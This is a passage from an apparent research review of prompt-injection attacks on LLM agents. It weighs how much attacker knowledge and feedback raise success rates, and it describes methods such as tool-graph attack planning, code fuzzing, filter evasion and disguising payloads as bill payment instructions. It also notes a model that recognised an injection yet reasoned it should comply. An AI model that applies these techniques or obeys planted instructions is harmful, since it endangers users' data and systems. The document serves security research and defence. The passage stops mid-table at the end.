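Knowing the names barely helped an attacker, but a wrong guess halved its success rate. The right user's name on its own added 0.3 percentage points and a wrong one subtracted 22.6, so an attacker would have to be about 99% sure of the name before using it would raise its expected success rate. An attacker that isn't sure can leave the name out, so a test that forced its uninformed attacker to guess would make knowing the names look far more useful than it is.

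In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) later varied the names in attacks meant to steal personal data that a banking agent had seen while working. The attack succeeded 12.7% of the time without names, 11.1% with either name wrong and 16.8% with both right. The right names helped a little more than in the earlier result, and a wrong one lowered the success rate much less. At such low rates, a handful of cases could account for the differences. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, since Damianakis and Psounis found that the same template, names included, rarely works on a recent model such as Claude Haiku 5.5.

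Knowing which product the target is may matter more than knowing what to call it. *IterInject* (2026), which describes a program that refines injections using feedback, compares starting texts written for Claude Code with general-purpose ones. The texts written for Claude Code succeeded 16.7% of the time and the general ones 11.5%. When one trivially easy target was excluded, the success rate of the Claude Code texts fell to 8.3%, but their advantage over the general ones grew. This is only a rough test of how much knowing the product helps, because the Claude Code texts may just have been better written.

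### Attacks for one task and attacks for any task

How much an attacker gains from knowing the user's task affects whether a test should provide it. The main evidence comes from Hofer and colleagues, who took five user tasks and four attacker's goals from each of AgentDojo's four domains (office work, banking, travel and the chat application Slack). They paired every task with every goal in the same domain, which gave 80 pairs. GPT-5 wrote the attacks using TAP, GPT-5-mini judged them, and the targets were Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.

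For the known-task attack, they ran a separate search on each pair. For the universal attack, they ran one search over 18 training pairs from three of the domains and used the resulting message on all 80 pairs, including some from training. They repeated each search four times with different random seeds and tried every finished message six times, so each success rate covers 1,920 runs of the target. They then repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini as the attacker.

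| Attacker | Target | Known task | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0.4% |

With GPT-5 as the attacker, knowing the task made no measurable difference. The gaps were about 12 runs out of 1,920 against Qwen3-4B and 4 against GPT-5, both in favour of the attacker that didn't know the task. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, knowing the task made the attack more than three times as successful against Qwen3-4B and seven times as successful against GPT-5.

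Hofer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding one attack that works across tasks. A strong attacker finds wording that works in many contexts, while a weaker one finds wording that works for only a few tasks. If they are right, skill can substitute for knowledge of the task. Withholding the task would then handicap attackers less as the models behind them improve, and a test whose attacker used a weak model and didn't know the task could badly understate the risk from a strong attacker.

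The experiment doesn't isolate knowledge of the task, though, because the two attackers differed in several other ways. The known-task attacker received the conversation its text would be inserted into, including the system message, and wrote the whole injection. The universal attacker received a description of the goals and tools in its training pairs, and wrote a prefix and suffix to go around a plain statement of the goal. Their instructions also listed slightly different strategies, and only the known-task list included referring directly to the tool calls the attack needs.

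The universal attacker knew less in advance, but its feedback was averaged over 18 pairs, which made it much less noisy, though less detailed, than feedback on a single pair. Its searches took about 2.4 hours each, compared with 0.6 hours for a known task.

The stopping rule may also have held the known-task attacker back. Its search stopped as soon as the judge's average score passed a threshold. On Qwen3-4B, where the judge often passed attacks that failed, a generic order claiming some authority often ended the search after one or two drafts, before the attacker had made much use of what it knew about the task. The universal search, by contrast, could stop early only after reaching the threshold on 80% of its training pairs.

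The universal rates also depend on only four searches for each target, compared with 320 for the known-task rates, so one unusually good or bad message could change them substantially. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write attacks, and even after the researchers reworded its instructions, about 23% of its searches ended in a refusal or an empty message. If one of its four universal searches ended that way, a quarter of the runs almost certainly failed. That alone would not explain the gap between GPT-5-mini's rate of 10.7% and GPT-5's 45.2%, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain.

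The two attacks had the same average success rate on GPT-5, but the universal attack worked on more pairs. It succeeded at least once on 24 of the 80 pairs (30%), compared with 11 (about 14%) for the known-task attack. If these counts include every run, the known-task messages worked about one time in three on the pairs they could break, and the universal messages about one time in six. Knowing the task may therefore make an attack more reliable where it works at all, without making it work on more pairs. A criminal targeting one victim would care about reliability, while one who plants text for thousands of agents would care more about breadth.

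Successful attacks on GPT-5 suggest why knowing more about the target could make attacks more reliable. GPT-5 mostly ignored text that tried to override the user's request. One successful attack instead posed as payment instructions inside a bill that the user had asked the agent to read. The attacker had to know that the agent would be reading a bill, but anyone who plants text in a bill already knows that. The universal attacker had to write text for any document, so in this respect it had less information than most real outsiders would.

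A cleaner experiment would hide only the user's request from the known-task attacker and let it keep the document, format, feedback and stopping rule. Until someone runs it, the result supports only the conclusion that a strong attacker can succeed without knowing the exact task on these benchmarks, at least against targets like these.

### Knowing where the agent will look

AgentDojo places the attacker's text where the agent is expected to find it. Knowledge of the task can then only affect whether the agent obeys, and an attacker outside a benchmark also has to get its text read. The chance of success is the product of two probabilities,

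$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{read}).$$

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the first factor matters. Agents do long investment banking, law and consulting tasks in shared workspaces of 115 to 328 files. The attacker is a colleague or collaborator who can add files to the workspace but may not know which files the agent will open. In some attacks, the attacker knows three or four keywords from the user's request, such as a company's name and the kind of analysis wanted, which people could pick up in ordinary office conversation. They put these keywords in the names of the files they add, so that the files look relevant to the task.

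Yang and colleagues compared attacks with and without the keywords. Knowing the keywords generally raised both the share of runs in which the agent read the planted text and the share in which the attack succeeded. This comparison comes closer than the universal one to varying a single item of information, although the keywords are only a fragment of the task.

An attack can succeed much more often if the file containing it has a name that makes the agent more likely to open it. Suppose an agent opens 10 of 175 files and obeys a planted instruction half the time it sees one. It opens a file with a random name about 6% of the time, so the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If a well-chosen name raises the chance of opening the file to 50%, the success rate rises to 25%, even though the agent is no more likely to obey an instruction it sees.

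Two other kinds of attack in the same benchmark give a rough idea of how much fuller knowledge of the task might help when the user has told the agent to run a script. In one, the attacker knows the task and replaces a script made for it, while in the other, the attacker supplies a generic script without knowing the task. The first succeeded in 81% to 84% of runs on average across twelve models, depending on the variant, and the second in 73%. The scripts and the way they reach the agent also differ, so knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap of about ten points. The generic script probably succeeded so often because the user had given the agent permission to run it.

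Greater control can also replace knowledge of the task. In a third kind of attack, the attacker has no keywords but can run a background program that watches which shared files the agent opens. When the agent reads one, the program replaces it with a version that directs the agent to the attacker's text if the agent opens the file again. The attacker therefore doesn't need to predict where the agent will look.

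### The system prompt and the rest of the context

No published experiment seems to have run the same injection attack with and without access to the target's system prompt while holding everything else fixed. Researchers have put a lot of effort into showing that system prompts leak, but extraction studies don't test whether having the prompt makes an injection more likely to succeed.

Some experiments give indirect evidence of how much the system prompt helps. In the comparison by Hofer and colleagues, the known-task attacker saw the system message along with the task, and GPT-5 gained nothing measurable from the two together. The prompt may have helped while another difference between the attacks cancelled the gain, but the result doesn't support the idea that the prompt helps a lot.

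The AutoPI attacker of Damianakis and Psounis broke more than 70% of AgentDojo's scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B without seeing the system prompt, while the fixed template broke 10.4%. With several hundred attempts per scenario, an attacker clearly didn't need the prompt to do well on that model. AutoPI rarely succeeded on Claude Haiku 5.5, so seeing the prompt could have helped much more there, but Damianakis and Psounis didn't test a version that had it.

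AgentDojo may also be a poor benchmark for measuring how much knowing the system prompt helps an attacker. The original experiments gave nearly every model the same general-purpose system prompt, so an attacker who read it would have learned little about any particular application. A company's prompt may specify which senders the assistant trusts, when it must ask for confirmation, or what phrase marks an approved request. An attacker who knew such a rule could write a message that satisfies it. A useful experiment would need prompts with rules like these, and the attacker would see them in half the runs.

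The attack on SecAlign by Pandya and colleagues shows how an attacker who has the model's weights can use knowledge of the entire prompt. A language model has many attention heads, each of which determines how much the model draws on different parts of its input. The attack first finds which heads matter by computing how strongly a small change in each head's attention would change the probability of the output the attacker wants. It then searches for tokens that make those heads concentrate on the planted instruction.

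The model's attention is divided between the planted instruction and the rest of the context. An attacker who doesn't know the system prompt and the user's request can't calculate how much attention the instruction will get, and has to optimise against made-up contexts. This is a reason to expect that knowing the context helps a white-box attack, but the headline success rates against SecAlign come only from attacks that had this knowledge, so they don't show how much it helped.

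The original evaluations of SecAlign assumed the same full knowledge, so the new attack's advantage over GCG came from its method and its slightly longer text, not from extra information. Pandya and colleagues also found, as Hofer and colleagues did on Qwen3-4B, that GCG's loss fell about as fast without gradient guidance as with it.

It is less clear whether their attack needs the exact context. Narisetty and colleagues cite success rates of up to 85–95% for it on unseen prompts, against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor. If that figure is right, the attack can work without the exact prompt. But these rates are higher than the headline rates on known prompts, so they must come from a different set-up, and the difference between them doesn't measure how much knowing the context helps.

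### The defence

At least one direct comparison tests how much it helps to know the defence. A search against MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know the defence's design and in 95% when it did. Other well-known increases come from comparisons that change two things at once. For example, Nasr and colleagues report a rise from 0% to 69% against a prompting defence on GPT-5 Mini, but the 0% comes from a fixed template and the 69% from an adaptive search, so the attack method changed along with the attacker's knowledge.

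Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent comes closer to isolating the effect of this knowledge, because both attacks used fixed templates and no feedback. A language model writes the rules that Progent enforces, and can loosen them after reading a tool's result. The attack targeted this model by presenting the malicious action as a routine, already approved step, in the hope that the model would add it to the permitted list.

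The average success rate was lower than with the standard template, but only because the rate on Slack fell from 10.8% to 4.2%; in banking it rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. In the third application, office work, no attack succeeded under any condition, even without Progent. Each run paired eight user tasks per application with every attacker goal, so these changes amount to one to three cases per run.

Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the message look harmless to the model that writes the rules also made it sound less like an order, so the agent was less likely to follow it. They could have checked this by trying the message on an agent without Progent, but they tested that agent only with the standard template. If the message had also done worse than the template there, the softer wording would be to blame, and knowing about Progent might still have been useful.

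The test has other limits. The small model that served as the agent also wrote Progent's rules, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. The work has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from a company that builds its own security tools on the same kind of defence. However, Progent's developers reported similarly low rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, for attacks they had designed against the rule-writing model.

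The contrast with MELON suggests that how much it helps to know a defence depends on what the attacker can do with the knowledge. The MELON attacker learned of a condition it could write straight into its message, which was to act only when the task was not a summary. The Progent attacker learned that it had to persuade a second model with the same text. It might have done better by looking for harmful actions that the rules already allowed, which Narisetty and colleagues name as their next experiment.

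## How much it helps to know the tool list and the source code

An attacker has to know which actions exist to look for harmful ones that a defence already allows. A tool list gives the name of each tool, what it does, the arguments it takes and often what it returns. The attacker can use this to work out which tools produce something that another tool needs.

Suppose the passport number in the earlier example is in a message from two years ago, rather than in something the user told the email assistant. Without the tool list, the attacker can only describe its goal of obtaining the number. From the list, it learns that the fetching tool accepts a search term and returns the text of messages, and that the sending tool takes a recipient and a body. The attacker can then try to make the assistant search for the passport and then email the result to the attacker's address. If the list showed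 that the fetching tool could only return today's messages, the attacker could rule out this plan without spending attempts on it.

Knowing the tools may help the attacker little when an attack takes only two calls, since the target can often plan those by itself. It should help more with a longer sequence, which has more steps that can fail.

Source code shows how the program handles tool calls and their results, which a tool list usually does not. It might reveal that the assistant asks for confirmation before sending a new email but not before forwarding one, or that the sending tool never checks the recipient. It also shows where the program places an email in the model's context, and whether it saves summaries of emails to a memory that the assistant treats as the user's own notes in later sessions.

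*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw, since patched, in a popular open-source agent. The name of one of the agent's tools suggested that it searched documents with a permission check, but the tool ran part of its input as Python code if the input contained a particular keyword. An attacker who knew only the tool's name would have had no reason to try that keyword.

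### Attacks planned from a tool list

The attackers in *T-MAP* and in Mao and colleagues' tests of coding agents have a tool list or something close to it. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also gives its attacker a tool list, but has it look for harmless requests that lead to harm when an agent works across several services.

| Method | What the attacker knows in advance | What it observes | What it can change |
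|---|---|---|---|
| *T-MAP* | tool definitions | the transcript and a four-level verdict | the user's request |
| Jung and colleagues | descriptions of 914 tools in 30 services | replies, tool results and where a run stopped | the user's requests and the starting state of the services |
| Mao and colleagues | the task, the goal, which agent it faces, the public tool interface and any exposed files | the transcript and the judge's verdict | the user's messages or one piece of outside content |

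In *T-MAP*, baselines that had a tool list but no feedback achieved little. One used the tool definitions to write a single request for each of 64 combinations of harm and style. On GPT-5-mini, 1.9% of these requests led to completed harm, averaged over five sets of tools. A second baseline wrote more requests in the same way, up to T-MAP's 300 attempts per set, and reached 10.0%, compared with 57.8% for T-MAP. The agent refused 87.8% of the first baseline's requests outright, so in most cases the attacker's understanding of the tools made no difference.

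A stronger baseline kept its best requests and rewrote them without analysing the transcripts, and 32.5% of its final requests led to completed harm. The agent refused 23.1% of this baseline's final requests, compared with 12.5% of T-MAP's. When the agent did not refuse, T-MAP's requests led to completed harm about 66% of the time, compared with about 42% for the baseline's. Most of T-MAP's advantage therefore came after the agent had started to comply, when it still had to make the right tool calls.

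In an ablation, removing T-MAP's graph of past tool calls lowered the rate of completed harm from 58.4% to 45.7% and raised the share of requests ending in tool errors from 11% to 20%. However, T-MAP builds the graph from its own attempts, so the ablation measures the value of feedback. None of the experiments withheld the tool definitions.

Jung and colleagues build their graph before the first attempt. A language model reads each tool's description and lists the tool's effects $\mathcal{E}$, its preconditions $\mathcal{P}$ and the harms it could cause. The program draws an arrow from tool $t_i$ to tool $t_j$ if

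$$(\mathcal{E}_{t_i} \times \mathcal{P}_{t_j}) \cap \mathcal{R} \neq \emptyset,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of pairs in which the model judges that the effect can satisfy the precondition. For example, creating a document satisfies a sharing tool's need for an existing document, but reading one does not give permission to change who can see it.

The resulting graph has 29,367 arrows, about 3.5% of the possible ordered pairs. If they were spread evenly, fewer than two in a million sequences of five tools would have an arrow from each tool to the next. The program starts from a tool that can cause a chosen harm and follows arrows backwards at random to collect the steps that lead to it. It then generates a harmless request and a starting situation in which those steps would do damage. In one case, a user asked the agent to settle a disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing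 team. The agent posted the customer's details in a Slack channel that an outside debt-collection company could read.

When a run stalls, the program identifies the missing precondition, corrects the graph and rebuilds the earlier steps. One workflow stopped because the agent lacked an authenticated data source. After the program added steps to log in and find the source, the agent posted the company's treasury holdings to a channel with 214 members.

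Across four models, an average of 19.2% of the new method's scenarios ended in harm, ranging from 7.6% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% on GLM-5.2. STAC, an earlier method in which a language model proposes the tool sequences itself, reached 10.5%. The new method also exercised 41.5% of the tools, compared with 13.9% for STAC. Paths drawn at random from the graph caused harm 18.0% of the time, and repaired paths, all of which had failed before, did so 15.5% of the time.

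These results suggest that a graph is a good way to organise a tool list, but they don't show how much the list itself helps, because STAC worked with the same tools. Jung and colleagues did not test their method without the graph. They ran each configuration once and did not equalise effort across the methods. The success rate also depends heavily on how they counted. They required two judges to agree, and accepting either judge's verdict would have raised the average to 43.1%. Both judges found evidence of harm after the user's first message in only 1.1% of scenarios. In most of the other successful scenarios, the program had written follow-up requests in response to what the agent did.

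Mao and colleagues have their attacker record an explanation for each successful attack, including the condition that makes the attack work and the evidence that would refute the explanation. One explanation is that several edits to a build configuration can each look routine but together remove a security scan. To reuse this explanation, the attacker has to find another safeguard that small changes could remove, which it may be able to do by reading the exposed files.

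With one attack per new case and no feedback, this attacker succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other methods. Part of the lead may come from stronger models, since the other methods searched with Qwen-3.7-Max and this one with Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. When Mao and colleagues reran their method with Qwen against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it tied with the best alternative on one benchmark and led by about 11 points on another and 1 point on the third. Removing the requirement to say what would refute an explanation lowered the success rate by 13.4 points on average. They did not test the attacker without the tool interface or the transcripts.

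### Scanning source code for unsafe data flows

An attacker with the source code can start from the places where an agent could do damage and work backwards. Security researchers have long used taint analysis on ordinary software to trace whether text from an outsider can reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs code or queries a database. Liu and colleagues adapted this method to agents with a program called AgentFuzz, which works in five steps.

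1. It scans the code for calls to dangerous functions and traces each one back through the functions that lead to it.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use them.
3. The program runs the agent on the request, records which functions ran, and scores how close the run came to the dangerous call.
4. It rewrites the best requests. If the agent chose the wrong tool, it changes what the request asks for. If a condition in the code blocked the way, it calculates a value that would satisfy the condition and puts that into the request.
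5. Once a request reaches the dangerous call, it inserts a harmless test payload and checks whether the payload arrives.

The program examined 828 dangerous calls in 20 open-source agents and found 34 flaws in 14 of them. Liu and colleagues confirmed all the flaws by hand, and the flaws had received 23 CVE identifiers by the time of publication. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that scans code for candidates, reported 10 real flaws and 332 false alarms on the same agents. Many of the false alarms were calls that a user's text could not influence or that the developer had protected with a check. The comparison of coverage is a little unfair to LLMSmith, because 16 of the 25 flaws it missed involved functions that were not on its list of dangerous ones.

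AgentFuzz also misses some flaws. One of 83 randomly sampled calls that it had treated as safe was exploitable. The agent stored the payload during one exchange and ran it during the next. At that rate, the remaining calls would contain about ten more such flaws, though a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

An ablation by Liu and colleagues partly measures how much the source code helps. When they replaced the starting requests derived from the code with standard attack prompts, the number of flaws found fell from 34 to 19. The altered version still used the code to score and rewrite its requests, so an attacker without the code might have found even fewer.

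*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that involve more than one tool. For example, an agent might download a file from a web page with one tool, save it with another and run it with a third. Each step is reasonable, but together they let the page's author run code on the user's machine. ChainFuzzer uses tool interfaces and source code to find such chains, then repairs its requests by comparing the agent's transcript with the intended sequence. It reported 365 flaws in 19 of 20 agents, and 302 of them needed several tools.

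Without the search for chains, the program found 63 flaws, exactly the number that need only one tool, so this ablation may show little more than that a search for single tools finds single-tool flaws. Without the repair step, it found 96, because the first version of a request led the agent through the whole chain only 27% of the time, compared with 95% after repair. The attacker could use the code to choose a chain, but it needed transcripts to get the agent to follow that chain.

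The count of 365 is less firmly established than the 34, because Wu and colleagues rely on automatic checks and report no confirmation from the agents' developers. For shell commands, the check passes whenever text influenced by the payload reaches the function that runs commands, so the count could include tools meant to run whatever the user asks. The attacker is the user in 225 of the 365 cases. The other 140 involve outside content, which is how an injection reaches an agent.

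Other researchers have used related methods to find flaws. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports 36 ways to exhaust the resources of 16 out of 20 open-source agents, with 15 CVE identifiers assigned so far. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 75 repositories for unsafe flows from a model's output. Developers confirmed 7 flaws and fixed 5.

### Software flaws and model susceptibility

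A tool that runs unchecked input as code has a flaw whichever model uses it. Someone can find the flaw by reading the code and confirm it with one successful run. But whether the model will pass malicious input to that tool depends on the model and the wording of the attack. This can only be expressed as a rate, which takes repeated attempts to estimate.

Many attacks on agents need both. After confirming the 34 flaws with harmless payloads, Liu and colleagues tried malicious ones. All 34 flaws were exploitable, but exploiting 14 of them required extra text to overcome the model's refusal or the developer's instructions, and 5 required a way around restrictions on the code the agent could run. They found that agent developers often tell the model to reject dangerous requests when a check in the code would be enough. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, had such an instruction in its prompt.

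Wu and colleagues measured how much a model's resistance to attack can hide flaws in an agent's code. They tried to exploit 100 flaws they had already confirmed in agents running GPT-5.1, with five attempts per flaw. The original payloads worked in 18.2% of attempts, while variously disguised payloads worked in 88.6%. The code was equally unsafe in both tests, but a developer who saw only the first result might conclude that most of the flaws didn't matter. Changing the model could also raise or lower either rate without fixing any of the flaws.

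A model can also be susceptible when the code has no flaw of this kind. If the email assistant sends the passport number after following instructions in a planted message, the sending tool has worked as its developer intended. A scan for unsafe functions would find nothing wrong, because the failure is that the model called the tool.

Developers can still reduce this susceptibility by changing code. Mao and colleagues patched the conditions that made their attacks work, such as a missing authorisation check before a privileged action. On one benchmark, the patches cut the average attack success rate from 76.1% to 35.0% without retraining the models. The researchers replayed attacks written before the patches existed, so an attacker that could adapt to the patches might do better.

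The difference also affects what should guide a search. Conventional testing programs favour inputs that make new parts of the code run. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriGrey* that this works poorly for agents, because much the same code runs whether the model decides to read a file or overwrite one. Their program instead favours injections that produce a new sequence of tool calls. They report "33% additional efficacy" over a black-box baseline on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. The program also had a better way of rewriting injections, but its results got clearly worse when they switched off only the feedback from tool calls.

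## How much it helps to observe the target's behaviour

An attacker with enough attempts can succeed without any feedback, so a test of how much feedback helps must use a fixed number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues ran such a test with an internal OpenAI model as the attacker and a GPT-5-series model as the target. In each case, a high-priority message such as the system prompt contained an instruction, and the attacker had to fill a lower-priority message with text that would make the target break that instruction.

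The attacker either wrote a number of independent attacks or made the same number of attempts in sequence, seeing the result of each before it wrote the next. A case counted as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. More attempts helped in both conditions, but the sequential attacker broke more cases for the same number of attempts, especially when that number was large. A sequential attacker can improve by learning from earlier results, while independent attacks all have the same chance of success.

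Seeing the results may not explain the sequential attacker's whole lead. It could also see its own earlier drafts, which would help it avoid repeating an attack even if it didn't know how the drafts had done. A third condition, in which the attacker saw its drafts but not the results, would separate the two effects. The test also didn't separate the signals that GPT-Red's query tool returns, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

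### GPT-Red and human attackers

The largest published gap between an automated attacker and people comes from OpenAI's replica of a public competition in indirect prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. The gap may reflect GPT-Red's ability to query the target, but it may also reflect its training. GPT-Red had been through reinforcement learning on the scale of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, with the company's earlier models as targets, so it may have learned a good deal about how such models behave before it queried GPT-5.1.

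Other results from the same work give some idea of what access and training each contributed. GPT-5.5, the model from which OpenAI trained GPT-Red, had about the same average success rate as the human participants when it had to write a single attack without querying the target. It did much better with GPT-Red's query tool, which is good evidence that access helps even an attacker without special training. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries, which suggests that training helps too. GPT-Red also tended to make more queries than GPT-5.5, so training changed how much it used its access.

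Training also mattered in an exercise where GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 had the same access. Each had to make a coding agent leak data in ten tasks, and could move between the tasks and apply what it had learned. Over three runs each, they did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

None of these comparisons includes people who had both GPT-Red's query tool and the same number of attempts. The 71-percentage-point gap therefore combines the effects of training, access, effort and any other differences between the model and those people. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red isn't better than human testers in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

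### Success counts and reasons for failure

The attacker in AutoDojo normally sees only the number of user requests for which a message worked. Ma and colleagues also tried two more informative kinds of feedback, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and PIGuard filtering what the agent read.

In one version, the attacker learned whether its message had worked on each request. This helped most in the travel tasks, where the success rate rose from 8.6% to 15.7%, about ten more cases out of 140. However, this version also let the attacker optimise a separate message for each request, when it would normally need one message for all of them. The gain may have come more from tailoring the messages than from knowing where a shared message had failed.

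In the other version, the attacker's feedback included whether each failed message had been removed by the filter or ignored by the agent, along with internal details of the defence, such as PIGuard's classifier scores. The overall success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, about 18 fewer cases out of 389. Ma and colleagues explain that when the feedback showed the filter was catching its messages, the attacker rewrote them to get past the filter, which made them less effective at directing the agent.

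An attack on a filtered agent has to do both:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{pass}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{pass}).$$

Suppose a message passes the filter 30% of the time and the agent obeys it 60% of the time once it has passed, for an overall success rate of 18%. A softer message might pass 90% of the time but then persuade the agent only 15% of the time, for a success rate of 13.5%. An attacker that watches the filter's score would see the softer message as a large improvement, even though it succeeds less often. An attacker that simply counts successes would favour the original message, because the count depends on both the filter and the agent.

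The result comes from one run of a search that writes only six messages per goal, so it is weak evidence that detailed feedback harms attackers in general. The search by Nasr and colleagues also received the filter's confidence, and it did well against PIGuard. Its much larger budget let it find a message that passed the filter and then work on making the agent obey it.

People writing attacks by hand faced the same conflict in the email contest, LLMail-Inject. The agent was substantially more likely to make the tool call the attacker wanted when the defence had detected the attack than when it had missed it. About 29,000 distinct emails triggered the call, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defence. Abdelnabi and colleagues reported on each objective separately, so participants could see which part still needed work. Everyone received this feedback, so the contest can't show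 how much it helped.

Some detectors' verdicts can be more useful to an attacker than others. The contest's text classifiers caught 60–68% of attacks. If every submission is an attack, each verdict from these classifiers carries at least 0.9 bits of information, close to the one-bit maximum for a yes-or-no answer. A detector that used a language model to check whether an email contained an injection caught 99.4%, so its verdict carried only about 0.05 bits. A participant would have received the same answer almost every time, with little indication of which draft was better.

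Participants needed five to six times as many attempts to beat the language-model detector as to beat the text classifiers. A detector that misses fewer attacks would require more attempts even from someone who ignored its verdicts, so this ratio doesn't measure how much the feedback helped.

### Scores from an unreliable judge

A judge's score helps the attacker only if attempts with higher scores are closer to succeeding. Hofer and colleagues report error rates for TAP's judge on both targets, and the table converts these rates into counts per 1,000 attacks. The judge did not miss any successful attacks on either target.

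| | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that worked | 514 | 59 |
| Attacks the judge passed | 983 | 200 |
| Share of passed attacks that worked | 52.3% | 29.4% |
| Share of all verdicts that were right | 53.1% | 85.9% |

The last two rows point to opposite conclusions about where the judge did better, and neither is a good measure of how much it helped the attacker. On Qwen3-4B, attacks the judge passed were hardly more likely to work than attacks chosen at random (52.3% against 51.4%). On GPT-5, most of the judge's positive verdicts were wrong, but attacks it passed were five times as likely to work as attacks chosen at random. Its accuracy on GPT-5 was 85.9%, lower than the 94% a judge would have scored by failing every attack.

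Many of the errors came from attacks that seemed to work in the first response, which is all the judge grades, but failed during execution. For example, an email assistant might say it will send the passport number and then ask the user to confirm the address. GPT-5 often asked for more details like this, even when the injected text told it not to.

Such a judge can mislead a search in two ways. If the search stops at the first message the judge passes, the chance that this message works is no better than the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. On GPT-5, that would be about 29%, and allowing more attempts wouldn't help because the search has already stopped. If the search keeps going and selects the highest-scoring drafts, more rounds give it more chances to find whatever the judge scores highly, which may be drafts that make the assistant only promise to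 send an email.

Hofer and colleagues averaged the scores over repeated runs, which reduces noise from the agent's varying behaviour but can't correct a judge that consistently rewards the wrong behaviour. A developer could instead run the checker on each message the judge passes, and stop only when the checker confirms a success. On GPT-5, this would mean checking three or four messages for every real success. The judge would still save time, because it rejects about 80% of attacks after one response, before the agent finishes its run.

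### Replies and tool calls

Tests usually give the attacker both the target's reply and its tool calls, so there is little evidence on how much the reply helps by itself. There is better evidence on tool calls. In the experiments described earlier, *T-MAP*'s attacks were clearly worse without the record of past tool calls, as were those of Zhang and colleagues' attacker without feedback on tool sequences.

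Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, compare training on tool calls with training on success alone. They trained a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to rewrite six standard injection templates for attacks on an AgentDojo agent based on Qwen3-4B. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of outputs and makes the model more likely to produce the better one in each pair. The researchers could define "better" by whether an attack succeeded, or by how far the agent got through the tool calls that the attacker's goal requires:

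$$R = \frac{M}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of calls in the reference sequence and $M$ is how many of them, counting from the start, the agent made in order. If an attack needs the agent to read a file, find an address in it and send a message, an agent that stops after two steps scores 0.67. A success signal would treat that attempt the same as one the agent ignored completely.

| Training signal | Attack success rate | Average progress |
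|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Imitation of successful attacks | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Success or failure | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Progress, with all pairs counted equally | below 37.0% | 42.6% |
| Progress, with larger differences counted more | 41.8% | 46.6% |

Knowing the agent's progress didn't automatically make the attacker more successful. When every pair counted equally, the attacker got the agent further through the sequence on average but completed fewer attacks than one trained on success alone. Zhu and Yang suggest that small differences in progress added noise. When they gave larger differences more weight, the success rate rose to 41.8%, 4.8 percentage points higher than with success labels alone.

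The comparison is fairly well controlled, because all the trained versions drew on the same pool of attempts. The gain is uncertain, though, because the success rate is an equally weighted average over four domains, two of which had only 14 and 16 task-goal pairs in the test set.

Progress can also be misleading because the agent would make some of the calls an attacker wants even without an injection. In one case that Zhu and Yang describe, the attacker wanted the agent to list the Slack channels, read four of them and post their contents on a website. The attack failed, but a fixed template still scored 0.83, which corresponds to five of the six calls. The user had asked the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages, so an agent that had never seen an injection would probably have made much the same five calls. An attacker that learned from this score would be rewarded for calls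 that the user's request probably caused.

This may happen in other cases too. Across the test pairs, progress had a correlation of 0.21 with the overlap between the tools needed for the user's task and those needed for the attack, while success had almost no correlation with it. One remedy would be to subtract the progress the agent makes on the same task without an injection, so the attacker gets credit only for calls its message caused.

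### The target's reasoning

The target's reasoning can show why it did not act on an injected instruction. In several examples that Wallace and colleagues publish, GPT-5.6 notes in its reasoning that a tool result contains a malicious instruction, then carries on with the user's task. An attacker that saw only the tool calls couldn't distinguish this from a target that had never noticed the instruction. The difference matters because the attacker should disguise an instruction if the target recognises it as an attack, but make it more prominent if the target overlooks it.

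In another example, GPT-5.4's reasoning called the planted text an injection but concluded that the model should follow it anyway. An attacker could learn from this that hiding the attack from that model was unnecessary.

Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment comes closest to directly testing the effect of hiding the target's reasoning from the attacker. Attacks needed far fewer queries when the attacker could see the reasoning. But none of those attacks had to make an agent carry out an action, as an injection does, and an agent's tool calls may already reveal part of what its reasoning would.

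OpenAI's attackers do target agents, and the one for Atlas sees the agent's reasoning. However, the comparisons described above vary whether the attacker can query the target at all, not whether it sees the target's reasoning. A direct test would give the same attacker the same number of queries in every run and delete the reasoning from the transcripts in half of the runs. Both halves would keep the tool calls and replies, so that any difference came from the reasoning.

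### Probabilities and gradients

Richer signals about the target do not always lead to better attacks. An attacker with the target's weights can compute exact probabilities and gradients, the richest signals available. GCG uses these gradients, while TAP works from text and an unreliable judge, yet Hofer and colleagues found that TAP beat GCG on Qwen3-4B.

| Attack | Access to the target | Known task | Universal |
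|---|---|---|---|
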